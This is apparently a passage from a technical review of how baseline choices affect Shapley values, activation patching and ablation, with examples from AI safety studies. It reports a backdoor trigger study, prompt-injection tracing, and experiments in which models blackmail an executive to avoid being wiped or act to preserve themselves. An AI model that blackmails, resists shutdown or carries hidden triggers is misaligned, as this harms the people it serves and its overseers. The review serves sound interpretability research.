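The main argument for conditional values is that they rely on realistic inputs. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) credits both Frye and colleagues and Hooker and colleagues with the objection that random draws ignore dependencies between features. In the always-equal data, marginal values depend on the monitor's output for (1,0), a request that never occurs there. A trained network's output on such an input may be an accident of training, and marginal values would include that accident in the explanation.

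However, the original toy monitor, a·b², agrees with the topic-only monitor on all of this data, since both score (0,0) as 0 and (1,1) as 1, so their conditional values are identical, at 0.25 and 0.25. The two monitors would score a question about the history of toxins differently, but the data contains no such question, so conditional values don't reflect the difference. This is a serious weakness for a safety monitor, because people trying to evade it will look for requests unlike those in the data.

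Conditional values are also hard to estimate. If nobody else in the data shares any of a patient's exact measurements, then fixing one measurement leaves only that patient. Whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, so after averaging over all orderings, every feature gets the same amount. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting patients as matches if their measurements were close enough, but two tolerances gave different attributions.

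Proponents of marginal values argue that they show what the model itself uses. Lu credits Janzing et al. and Kumar et al. with showing that conditional values can fail to separate correlated features even when the model is much more sensitive to one than to the other. The marginal values above do separate them.

A defender of conditional values can reply that people sometimes need to know something other than which inputs a model uses. If a lender's model doesn't take applicants' ethnicity as an input but relies on postcodes that predict it, marginal values will give ethnicity no credit. An auditor who asks whether the scores carry information about ethnicity needs to know about that correlation, which conditional values can reveal. The engineer should still use marginal values or a fixed baseline to find out what would have changed a monitor's decision.

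### An audit with human reviewers

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these definitions affect people who use the explanations. It compared eight definitions, including two fixed baselines, both kinds of marginal draw and conditional values. It used five datasets covering maternal health, credit, income and card fraud, with two types of model for each.

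They kept everything else the same. For each definition, they trained a neural network to estimate the Shapley values quickly and showed reviewers the four largest attributions in the same bar chart format. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, some without an explanation. In each review, participants judged whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence. When they had an explanation, they also said whether it was clear or confusing.

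The table gives odds ratios for five of the definitions. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation. A ratio of 1.5 means the odds were 50% higher.

| What stands in for absent features | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Marginal, whole cases | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
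| Marginal, each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |

No definition reliably improved accuracy, but several raised confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people rely on a system more than its performance warrants. The accuracy estimates have standard errors of about 0.2, so the study could have missed moderate gains or losses.

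The first two rows differ only in the fixed baseline, yet reviewers found the zero version much more confusing, even though it scored best on a deletion test. A good score on that test therefore did not mean that people would find the explanation clear.

The result for conditional values needs some caution because the network's most important feature matched the one from a much more thorough calculation only 63% of the time. The match was 53% for a definition based on counterfactual cases, which raised confidence almost as much (1.55), and 80% to 90% for the other six. The networks were thus least accurate for the two definitions that raised confidence most, and some of those more confident reviewers were looking at the wrong leading feature. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also caution that language models may give different results.

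### Removing words from a text

With text, a user must first decide what counts as a feature. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models that classify table rows written as text, gives the example of deleting the "5" from "Age: 50". This leaves an age of zero, which may itself affect the model's output. *TabSHAP* therefore removes the whole field, name and value together.

Deleting everything leaves an empty string, which a language model can still process. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, use the model's response to this string as their reference point. They also show that if the model samples its replies at random, the credits need not add up to the total, because the same coalition can give a different output each time. Storing and reusing the first output for each coalition ensures that they do. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), whose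 method does not use Shapley values, treats an absent token as one that could have been any token in the vocabulary.

Lu's experiments show how a realistic replacement can mislead. A version of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, classified the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative, and Lu ranks "plot" as the second most important word for that classification. To estimate the word's credit, Lu kept "is fun but" and had a language model fill in the rest. The classifier gave "practice is fun but brief" a 0.51 probability of being negative, and "plot is fun but brief" a probability of 0.03. In this comparison, restoring "plot" makes the review look less negative because "practice" itself pushed the classifier towards "negative".

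Lu's remedy multiplies the output without the original word by a weight between 0 and 1, which is high when the replacement word alone leaves the model unsure of the label. Lu tested this on five datasets with BERT and the related model RoBERTa. With BERT, random draws scored better than conditional ones on three datasets, and weighting improved both kinds of draw.

The weighted results are no longer Shapley values, though. Suppose the model outputs 0.8 with either the original word or its replacement, so the word makes no difference. With a weight of 0.5, the word still gets a credit of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Like DiffID, the evaluation used its own baseline, in this case padding, although Lu reports similar results with deletion.

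### Tracing refusals and harmful outputs

Deletion makes most sense when the features are whole documents. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's output to passages in a long context, for instance after an attacker has planted false or malicious text. Its value function is the probability that the model produces the same output when given the instruction and a subset of the passages. The baseline is the instruction alone, which is an ordinary input.

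*TracLLM* explains why removing one passage at a time is not enough. Suppose a planted command and a genuine article both lead the model to give the same release date. Removing either one changes little, because the other still produces the answer. Shapley values also measure each passage's effect when the other is absent, so both get credit. *TracLLM* departs from the standard formula by averaging only the largest contributions, for example the top 20%. In one test, it identified 89% of the malicious passages inserted by an attack.

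Deleting words from a short prompt is riskier. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) study harmless prompts that models refuse, such as "How to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights?" They use SHAP, integrated gradients and feature ablation to find the words that trigger refusals by Llama-3.1-8B. SHAP matched the trigger words marked in their dataset with an accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.76 and 0.71 for the other two methods. They do not state what replaced absent words in SHAP or which baseline they used for integrated gradients.

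Suppose the model refuses the Christmas lights prompt 40% of the time, refuses "How to strangle" 90% of the time, and never refuses when "strangle" is absent. If SHAP deletes words and treats the verb and its object as the two features, "How to strangle" is one of the coalitions. The verb then gets (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65 and the object gets −0.25. The verb's credit exceeds the full prompt's refusal rate because it partly reflects a more alarming prompt, not the one the user sent. With "How to untangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights?" as the baseline, the verb gets 0.4 and the object gets 0. Both methods give "strangle" the most credit, but only deletion shows that the object made the prompt look safer.

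The choice of baseline can also affect the model's behavior if the attributions guide an intervention. Yuan and colleagues used the words that SHAP identified to reduce refusals, for example by weakening the model's attention to them. On Llama-3-8B, this raised compliance with safe prompts from 88.4% to 93.6%, but it also raised compliance with unsafe prompts from 65.0% to 78.5%. If SHAP identified different words under a different baseline, the intervention would suppress different parts of the prompt.

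Their accuracy figure measures agreement with the people who marked the trigger words, but the model may have relied on other words. Islam and Surdeanu (2026) face the same problem in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. They applied SHAP to a classifier of unsafe prompts, masking tokens relative to a baseline input, and compared the highlighted words with labels generated by GPT-4o-mini. SHAP's best score was about 46 out of 100, against about 80 for their own system, which they trained on labels of this kind. The low score may mean that SHAP misdescribed the classifier, or that the classifier relied on words GPT-4o-mini would not have chosen.

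Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, varied the definition of absence. They studied models that answer questions about images, and used Shapley values to score how closely an answer follows what the model would have said from the text alone. A positive score indicates reliance on the text. On 100 questions, they compared six ways of removing image and text tokens, including blocking the model's attention to them, substituting an average embedding, and blacking out or blurring parts of the image.

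Each alternative ranked the questions in nearly the same order as attention blocking, with rank correlations of at least 0.947. But for questions the model got wrong, the average score was +0.181 with attention blocking and −0.154 with average embeddings. A researcher could use either method to find the answers that relied most on text, but would reach different conclusions about whether the typical wrong answer relied on text at all.

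As an independent comparison of the methods, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues removed the entire image with each one and checked how closely the model's answers matched those it gave with no image. Attention blocking came closest, with a divergence of 0.37, against 1.38 to 3.27 for the other five. That is a good reason to prefer it here, since the score depends on what the model would output without the image. If a refusal study's baseline is meant to represent a prompt without certain words, the study could run a similar check by comparing the model's output when those words are masked with its output on a prompt that omits them.

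## Corrupting a prompt with noise or replacing it with a counterfactual

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are mostly used to attribute a model's behaviour to parts of the input, while activation patching attributes it to parts of the model, using a second run of the same model as the baseline. Researchers usually produce that run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the important words, or by swapping those words for similar ones to get a counterfactual prompt. The choice can change which components appear responsible for a behaviour.

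### Three runs and one scale

The earlier example of patching from an Eiffel Tower prompt into a Colosseum prompt involved three runs. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) call them the *clean run* (the Eiffel Tower prompt), the *corrupted run* (the Colosseum prompt) and the *patched run* (the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the clean run).

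The usual measure is the *logit difference* (LD), the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Paris" minus "Rome". A component that raises every city equally leaves it unchanged. Researchers then normalise the effect:

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour.

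The corrupted run appears in both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction, so it sets both the starting point and the scale. Suppose the clean run gives a logit difference of 4 and the patched run gives 2. If the corrupted run gives −4, because a prompt about the Colosseum makes "Rome" much more likely than "Paris", recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. If the corrupted run gives 1, because noise has only weakened the preference for "Paris", recovery is 1/3, or about 0.33.

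In a real experiment, the patched value would also depend on the baseline. Suppose instead that patching a component adds one unit to the logit difference, whichever baseline is used. Its recovery is then 1/8 with the first baseline and 1/3 with the second, so now the noisy baseline makes the component look more important. Recoveries from different baselines are hard to compare unless the researcher also publishes the raw logit differences.

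Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that, with a strong counterfactual, a patch can raise the logit difference just by damaging the model, because the damage weakens its confident wrong answer. If such a patch made the two cities' logits equal, the logit difference would rise from −4 to 0, a recovery of 0.5, without restoring any information about the Eiffel Tower. Looking at the two logits separately would reveal the problem.

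Corruption can also be too weak to remove the behaviour. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in prompts for five language models, and the models often still answered correctly. If the corrupted run in the example gives 3.5, a patch that raises it by only 0.25, to 3.75, has a recovery of 0.5. Noise that is slightly too weak causes the same problem.

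### Where the two methods disagree

Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of noise and token replacement. Their noise had a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. For replacement, they swapped the key words for similar ones with the same number of tokens.

Zhang and Nanda began with factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, using 145 pairs of prompts. Earlier researchers had used noise to argue that the model retrieves facts in the multilayer perceptrons of its early and middle layers while it processes the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda restored five adjacent layers at a time at that token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak barely stood out with replacement. When they varied the number of adjacent layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. Restoring several layers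 together also sharpened the peak, since restoring single layers produced a weak peak or none with either method.

In another model, GPT-J, however, Zhang and Nanda found that replacement gave the more concentrated pattern for addition and subtraction, by a factor of up to four. For multiplication, the two methods nearly matched. A noise result therefore can't be converted into a replacement result with a fixed correction factor.

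They also studied *indirect object identification*, in which GPT-2 small must complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had traced this behaviour to a circuit of attention heads, the separate units within each attention component. *Name movers* copy the answer to the output, and *negative name movers* counteract them. *Duplicate-token heads* signal that a name has appeared before, and *S-inhibition heads* use such signals to direct the name movers away from the repeated name.

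Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either by adding noise or by changing it to "Mary", and flagged heads whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table shows how many known heads they found when they measured effects by the probability of the correct name.

| Type of head | Known heads | Found with noise | Found with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | 0 | 1 |
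| Negative name mover | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Duplicate-token | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Induction (also responds to repetition) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The result for negative name movers comes from measuring effects as changes in probability. After replacement, the model gave "Mary" a probability of only 0.03, and a probability can't fall below zero, so no head could score below −0.03. The threshold for flagging a harmful head was about −0.027, and the missed head scored −0.022. Noise left the probability at 0.13, so a harmful head could score as low as −0.13. The logit difference has no such floor, and both methods found both heads when using it. The counts then differed only for duplicate-token heads, where noise found one and replacement found none.

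Which words the researcher corrupts can matter more than how the researcher corrupts them. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they missed at least two of the three name movers with every combination of method and measure. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three by logit difference with both noise and replacement, along with both negative name movers, but found no S-inhibition heads with either method. Corrupting the second "John" traces how the model detects which name is repeated, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" traces how it handles the names themselves.

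### Evidence that noise disturbs the model

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise takes the model off-distribution, and they looked for signs of this in the name mover heads. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". After replacement, they behave normally, with the two names' roles exchanged. After noise, they split their attention between the names, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

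That split is not conclusive, because a working mechanism might also divide its attention if it lacked information about which name was repeated. A second test, restoring the S-inhibition heads to their clean values, gives stronger evidence. It fully recovered the logit difference after replacement (1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49), so noise must have damaged something besides the information those heads carry. With noise, one duplicate-token head that normally helps also appeared to harm performance, probably because it reads the noisy embeddings directly.

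Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that noise results are illusory or inflated. They recommend replacement where possible, using noise only when no similar words of the same length exist. Two safety studies from 2026 suggest when the difference matters.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) traced how models that read both images and text judge whether a request is safe in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*. They built pairs of images that differ only in one small region, such as a traffic light that is green in one and red in the other. Across three models, they had 66 cases in which a model judged both images of a pair correctly, so swapping the images reversed the verdict. Adding noise to the unsafe image's embeddings reversed it in only 28 of the 66, even with three attempts each. In those 28 cases, the noise experiment and the image pairs located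 the layer at which the verdict reaches the final token within two layers of each other. The noise experiment could not locate that layer in the other 38.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) reports a larger discrepancy. The paper studies a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, in Gaperon-8B. The model's developers had trained it to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the phrase's embeddings either with noise or with those of common English words such as "the". With noise, the model produced repeated characters, code fragments and similar gibberish in 6 of 10 test cases.

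They then restored the clean state at the last token, one layer at a time. At layers 7, 15 and 31, recovery differed by no more than about 3 percentage points between the two baselines. At layer 3, it was 1% with noise and 47% with common words. They attribute this gap to heads in the next few layers, which still needed to read the rest of the phrase, where noise had left no usable information.

Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the circuit's structure does not depend on the baseline. The evidence supports this well for the later layers. But they place the midpoint of the trigger's build-up at layers 4 to 5, and with common words almost half the effect is already recoverable at layer 3. Someone trying to intercept the trigger as early as possible might choose a different layer depending on which experiment they read.

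### What a natural counterfactual leaves out

A natural counterfactual keeps the model closer to its normal operation, but it can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that respond differently to the two names, but misses those that detect a political leader or prepare the model to name a country, because they do the same thing on both prompts.

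This is Lipton's point about foils applied to a network's parts. In safety work, a researcher who replaces a toxin with an explosive in a harmful request will miss whatever the model uses to recognise danger, because both requests are dangerous and the model should refuse both.

Adding noise to Merkel's name would remove both her identity and the fact that she is a leader. This may account for part of the gap on factual prompts, where replacing one landmark with another preserves the information that the subject is a landmark. A researcher can also get the wider contrast without noise by choosing a less similar natural prompt.

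Heimersheim and Nanda show how the choice of counterfactual for "The Colosseum is in" depends on what a researcher wants to find. They would patch from an Italian version to find where a model represents the sentence's language, and from a sentence about the Louvre to find where it handles the landmark. To find what selects the attribute to recall, they would compare "in the city of" with "in the country of". *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) likewise uses two counterfactuals for multiple-choice questions. One changes the letter of the correct answer and the other changes its content, since a model could choose an answer in one place and attach the letter in another.

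A patched run mixes activations from two prompts, so it can be off-distribution even when both prompts are natural, as in the disc example from Grant and colleagues. To test methods for detecting misleading mixtures, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* adds pathways to real models. These pathways have no effect on the ordinary test prompts, and the researchers know which interventions succeed by an unnatural route because they added the pathways themselves.

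### Restoring a behaviour or breaking it

The three runs above test whether a clean activation can *restore* a behaviour in a corrupted run. Researchers can also copy in the other direction, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether it *breaks* the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring tests whether an activation is sufficient, while breaking tests whether it is necessary. (The literature calls these "denoising" and "noising", even when no random noise is involved.)

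In the toy monitor, a · b², restoring features and breaking them can lead to opposite conclusions. The clean prompt is the toxin recipe, (1,1), and the counterfactual is the weather remarks, (0,0). Restoring only the topic in the counterfactual gives 1 · 0² = 0, and restoring only the instruction gives 0 · 1² = 0, so neither seems to matter. But breaking either one in the toxin recipe lowers the score from 1 to 0, so both seem essential.

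The pattern reverses when two components can each produce a behaviour alone. Restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but breaking either one changes little because the other takes over. If a model had two such components for refusing harmful requests, a researcher who only broke them one at a time could conclude that neither was involved in refusal.

A closer counterfactual can remove the conflict. With the bread recipe, (0,1), as the baseline, restoring the topic raises the score from 0 to 1, and breaking it lowers the score from 1 to 0. The topic accounts for the full change in score under both tests. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in real models. They ranked attention heads by each test and correlated the two rankings; a correlation of 1 means the order is identical.

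| Change to the prompt | Correlation in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| One word, from singular to plural or back | 0.996 |
| Names swapped in the "John and Mary" task | 0.919 |
| All names replaced in the same task | 0.509 |

In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was only 0.15 when all names were replaced. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the two tests differ by an *interaction*, the extent to which a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. The interaction shrinks when changing the prompt alters either the component or the rest of the model only slightly. It is zero, however large these changes are, if the effects of the component and the rest of the model on the output are additive.

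Counterfactual prompts close to the original give more consistent rankings but leave out whatever the prompts share. More distant prompts bring in more components but make each one's score harder to interpret. According to *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), a head's score alone does not generally predict what happens after a change elsewhere in the circuit. The researcher has to make that change and measure the head's effect again.

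### Resampling the reasoning behind blackmail

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they act, and researchers can intervene on that text instead of on activations. They still have to choose what replaces the sentence whose influence they want to measure. A handwritten substitute may be something the model would never have produced at that point, so *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues for *resampling*, which means deleting the sentence and letting the model continue from there many times.

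They compared the two approaches by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or might otherwise discourage harmful acts. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other models or contexts had average effects near zero. Sentences resampled from the model at the same point had larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The model's immediate reactions differed less. In the blackmail scenario, it changed its plan after 67% of the resampled sentences and 62% to 65% of the others, though it ignored the others more than twice as often.

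In the scenario, the model is a company's email assistant and reads that an executive who is having an affair will wipe it at 5 p.m. Macar and colleagues wanted to know whether statements such as "My primary goal is survival" cause blackmail. From each of four models, they collected 20 chains of reasoning that led to blackmail, then resampled 100 continuations for every sentence.

Deleting a sentence once may not remove its idea, because the model may express it again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore also measured importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned. Under this stricter baseline, sentences that formed a plan stood out as important, whereas all types of sentence had looked about equally important after a single deletion. Self-preservation statements had almost no effect under the stricter baseline. They were also the easiest to remove, usually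 disappearing within one to four rounds of resampling.

Outcomes with and without self-preservation statements diverged by about 0.001 to 0.003, which is a shift of roughly two to four percentage points for an evenly balanced choice between two outcomes. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements are rationalisations rather than causes.

That conclusion holds for the model's statements about survival, but less clearly for self-preservation itself. The baseline removes those statements, but every resampled continuation still follows the emails about the wipe. A model could act on that threat without writing that it wants to survive. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and say it does not settle whether self-preservation occurs in current models.

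*SurvAIval* (2026), a newer study that tests AI agents in a range of situations, seems to suggest the opposite. A judge who could not see the agents' reasoning rated whether each agent had acted to preserve itself. When an agent considered its survival in its reasoning and did not reject it as a motive, the judge found self-preservation in 59% to 73% of episodes, depending on the model. When an agent decided in its reasoning that survival should not count, the judge found it in 14% to 20%.

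The two results are compatible. *SurvAIval* compares different episodes, and whatever leads an agent to preserve itself in one episode may also lead it to write about survival. Macar and colleagues keep the earlier reasoning fixed and remove only the later statement. The first comparison is useful for a monitor that predicts an agent's actions from its reasoning, but the second is better evidence about whether the statement causes those actions.

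### Matching the counterfactual to the claim

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a well-matched comparison. Two models judged ethical disputes with and without a user's suggestion that the story's author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in a Gemma model and from 72.3% to 62.5% in a DeepSeek model. A search of 500 responses from each model found that only 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek explicitly acknowledged the suggestion.

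Im and colleagues studied the effect of a suggestion in the prompt, and their counterfactual removed only that suggestion. Two sampled responses would differ in wording anyway, so they fed the model the same response after each prompt and compared its predictions for every next token. Any difference in the predictions therefore came from the suggestion. Using patching, they located much of its influence at the tokens of the question and at filler such as spaces and line breaks, where a person reading the reasoning would not look.

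In general, a counterfactual prompt should change only the claimed cause of the behaviour, and researchers should check that it changes the behaviour before patching anything.

| Claim | Counterfactual |
|---|---|
| The monitor flagged the toxin recipe because of its topic | The bread recipe |
| The monitor flagged it because it gives instructions | Remarks on the history of toxins |
| Writing about survival leads the model to blackmail | The same reasoning, resampled until the idea stays away |
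| The threat of a wipe leads the model to blackmail | The same emails without the planned wipe |

A researcher needs more than one counterfactual to show that a circuit recognises dangerous requests in general, and should vary the danger, the wording and the type of request. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using narrow changes to find candidate components, then confirming the circuit on a wide range of prompts by breaking everything outside it and checking that the behaviour remains. If noise is the only counterfactual available, the researcher should claim only that the component helps restore the behaviour after that noise, until a test with a natural prompt gives the same result.

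## Choosing what replaces a removed activation

Besides tracing the difference between two prompts, researchers ask broader questions, such as how much a component matters to a behaviour, or whether a circuit can produce the behaviour without the rest of the model. To answer these, they ablate the component, or everything outside the circuit, by replacing its activations with values they have to choose, and then measure how the output changes.

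### Four kinds of ablation

*Zero ablation* replaces the activation with zeros. *Mean ablation* uses the component's average activation over a set of prompts, and *resample ablation* uses its activation on another prompt. *Optimal ablation* uses a constant trained to keep the model's outputs as close as possible to the original ones on average.

Suppose a component outputs a single number, which the model adds directly to its score for refusing a request. The output is 4 on the clean prompt, 3 on average and 2 on one counterfactual prompt.

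| Ablation | Replacement value | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4 |
| Mean | 3 | 1 |
| Resample | 2 | 2 |

All three effects are correct. The component contributes 4 units in total, 1 more than on a typical prompt and 2 more than on the counterfactual. If squared error measures closeness, the optimal constant here equals the mean, 3, but the two can differ in a real network.

The component's average output of 3 units may carry information common to all the prompts, such as the fact that they are requests. Zero ablation removes that information along with everything else the component writes. Mean ablation keeps it and removes only what varies from prompt to prompt. Resampling also keeps whatever the two prompts share, but adds details from the other prompt, which may conflict with the rest of the current one.

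Replacing an activation with its mean can preserve information that the ablation was meant to remove. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which looks for circuits in a model that fits formulas to data, reports that mean ablation produced circuits of length zero for addition and multiplication. The averages presumably carried enough information for the model to perform both operations with every component ablated, and the researchers excluded these results.

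Zero is not always the most damaging replacement. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting parts of an image classifier to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means, probably because many units in such networks already output zero on ordinary images but may rarely output their mean.

### Removing a direction

Researchers can also ablate a direction within an activation, such as one associated with refusal. They usually subtract the activation's projection onto that direction, which sets the projection to zero. This is neutral only if the activations from ordinary inputs already have a projection of zero.

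Suppose harmless requests project to about 5 on the refusal direction and harmful ones to about 8. Setting a harmful request's projection to zero moves it past the harmless requests, from about 3 units above them to 5 units below. Setting it to 5 would make the request resemble a harmless one on this direction. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that zeroing the projection is not guaranteed to leave a meaningful activation, and reports a model that produced nonsense as a result.

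### Scoring one circuit in several ways

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much such choices affect the scores of published circuits. They began with the GPT-2 small circuit for the "John and Mary" task. The original study had ablated everything outside the circuit by replacing activations with their averages over prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". With this ablation, 87% of the full model's logit difference remained.

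The circuit scored lower when Miller and colleagues resampled activations from individual three-name prompts instead of using means. The drop was statistically significant when they ablated whole components, but not when they ablated the connections between them.

Cutting connections made a larger difference. Ablating a component changes what it sends to every later component, while cutting a connection changes what it sends to only one. The original study had described its circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole components, which left some connections outside the circuit intact. Miller and colleagues cut all the connections outside the circuit, at the token positions the original study had specified, and the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This casts doubt on the original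 account, because the test matches its hypothesis more closely than the one that gave 87%.

The circuit's score also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original study used the first method, and the second gave its circuit a substantially higher score. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while matching it poorly on many prompts.

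Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit that recalls which sport a famous athlete plays. They measured the share of prompts on which the model ranked the right sport first among football, baseball and basketball. The circuit scored 0% under resampling, far below its score under mean ablation.

The counterfactual prompts explain much of this. Each one named an athlete from a different sport, so the resampled activations promoted a wrong answer. When Miller and colleagues ablated the whole model, it scored about 33% with mean ablation, the rate for random guessing, but 0% with resampling. They argue that the circuit's score does not refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with either replacement, which suggests the recall happens there.

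### A connection that carries only position

Miller and colleagues argue against the idea that each task has a true circuit, which some ablations measure better than others. They use a tiny transformer whose workings are fully known, because a tool called Tracr compiled it from a short program instead of training it.

The model reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. One connection runs from the input to an attention head, and the model uses it only to get the position of each letter.

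If a researcher resamples this connection from another string, nothing changes, because the third letter has the same position code in every string. She concludes that the connection is not part of the circuit. If she sets it to zero instead, the position code disappears and the output goes wrong, so she concludes that it is. Both experiments are sound. Which conclusion is right depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task, and she has to decide that herself because knowing the program does not settle it.

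An earlier study did not account for this when it tested three algorithms for finding circuits. All three relied on resampling, but the study scored them against the zero-ablation circuit, and they appeared to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the resampling circuit instead and adapted two of them to work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". For the "John and Mary" prompts, they recommend zero ablation to find a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation to find one that only chooses which name to output.

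The same reasoning applies to a circuit for refusing harmful requests. If a researcher replaces the activations outside the circuit with their averages over harmful requests, those averages may still indicate that the request is harmful. The circuit could then score well even if no part of it detects harm. If the averages came from harmless requests instead, the circuit itself would have to detect the harm to score well.

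A precisely stated task often rules out some replacements, so the choice is still not arbitrary. Some results also don't depend on it. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to add one to the answer of every sum. The researchers ablated the attention heads they thought responsible, using zeros, means and values specific to each prompt. With each replacement, the model returned to ordinary addition on 100% of the test cases.

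### The case for one best replacement

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that one kind of ablation is canonical for measuring a component's importance. They ask how well the model could have performed on a task without the component, and define the replacement accordingly:

a\* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ]

M(X) is the model's normal output on prompt X, and M_A(X, a) is its output with component A fixed at a. The loss L here measures how far fixing A moves the output probability distribution, and E is the average over the task's prompts. Li and Janson start the constant a at the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

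They distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It *deletes* information about the current prompt, and the researcher wants to measure the effect of that deletion. It may also *spoof* the model by supplying false information. Suppose the model relies on a single component to distinguish two equally common inputs with different answers. If that information is removed, a well-calibrated model gives each answer a probability of one half, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the activation for the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite.

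Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete the same information, because neither a constant nor an activation from an independently drawn prompt carries information about the current prompt. Resampling is equivalent to trying many constants and averaging the losses, and that average cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant. Li and Janson conclude that any loss above that of optimal ablation comes entirely from spoofing.

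The optimal constant can differ from the mean when the model is nonlinear. Suppose a component's activation is 2 on half the prompts and 4 on the other half, and the model outputs its square, giving 4 and 16. Replacing the activation with zero gives an average squared error of 136, resampling gives 72, and the mean gives 37. The best constant is √10, or about 3.16, which makes the output 10 and gives an error of 36.

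In GPT-2 small, the differences were much larger. On the "John and Mary" task, the typical component's loss under optimal ablation was 11% of its loss under zero ablation, 18% of its loss under resampling and 33% of its loss under mean ablation. If Li and Janson are right, spoofing caused most of the loss under the other three methods.

Optimal ablation also produced component rankings closest to those from carefully matched counterfactual prompts, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation. It has the practical advantage of not needing matched prompts, which can be hard or impossible to write for more general behaviours.

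With 1,000 connections, the best circuits Li and Janson found had 62% lower loss under optimal ablation than under mean ablation, and 88% lower than under resampling. The hand-built circuit also looked better under optimal ablation. Under the other methods, an algorithm could find smaller circuits with 84% to 85% lower loss than the hand-built one, but under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. Li and Janson count this in their method's favour because the hand-built circuit came from careful human analysis. Their argument assumes that circuit is nearly correct, which Miller and colleagues' results make less certain.

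### What a safety auditor needs to know

Optimal ablation is a good way to test whether a model could perform well without a component. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) uses a similar idea to shrink networks. It scores each unit by the smallest increase in loss that replacing it with a constant could cause, then replaces the lowest-scoring units with their best constants. Minimising loss makes sense there because people will use the altered network.

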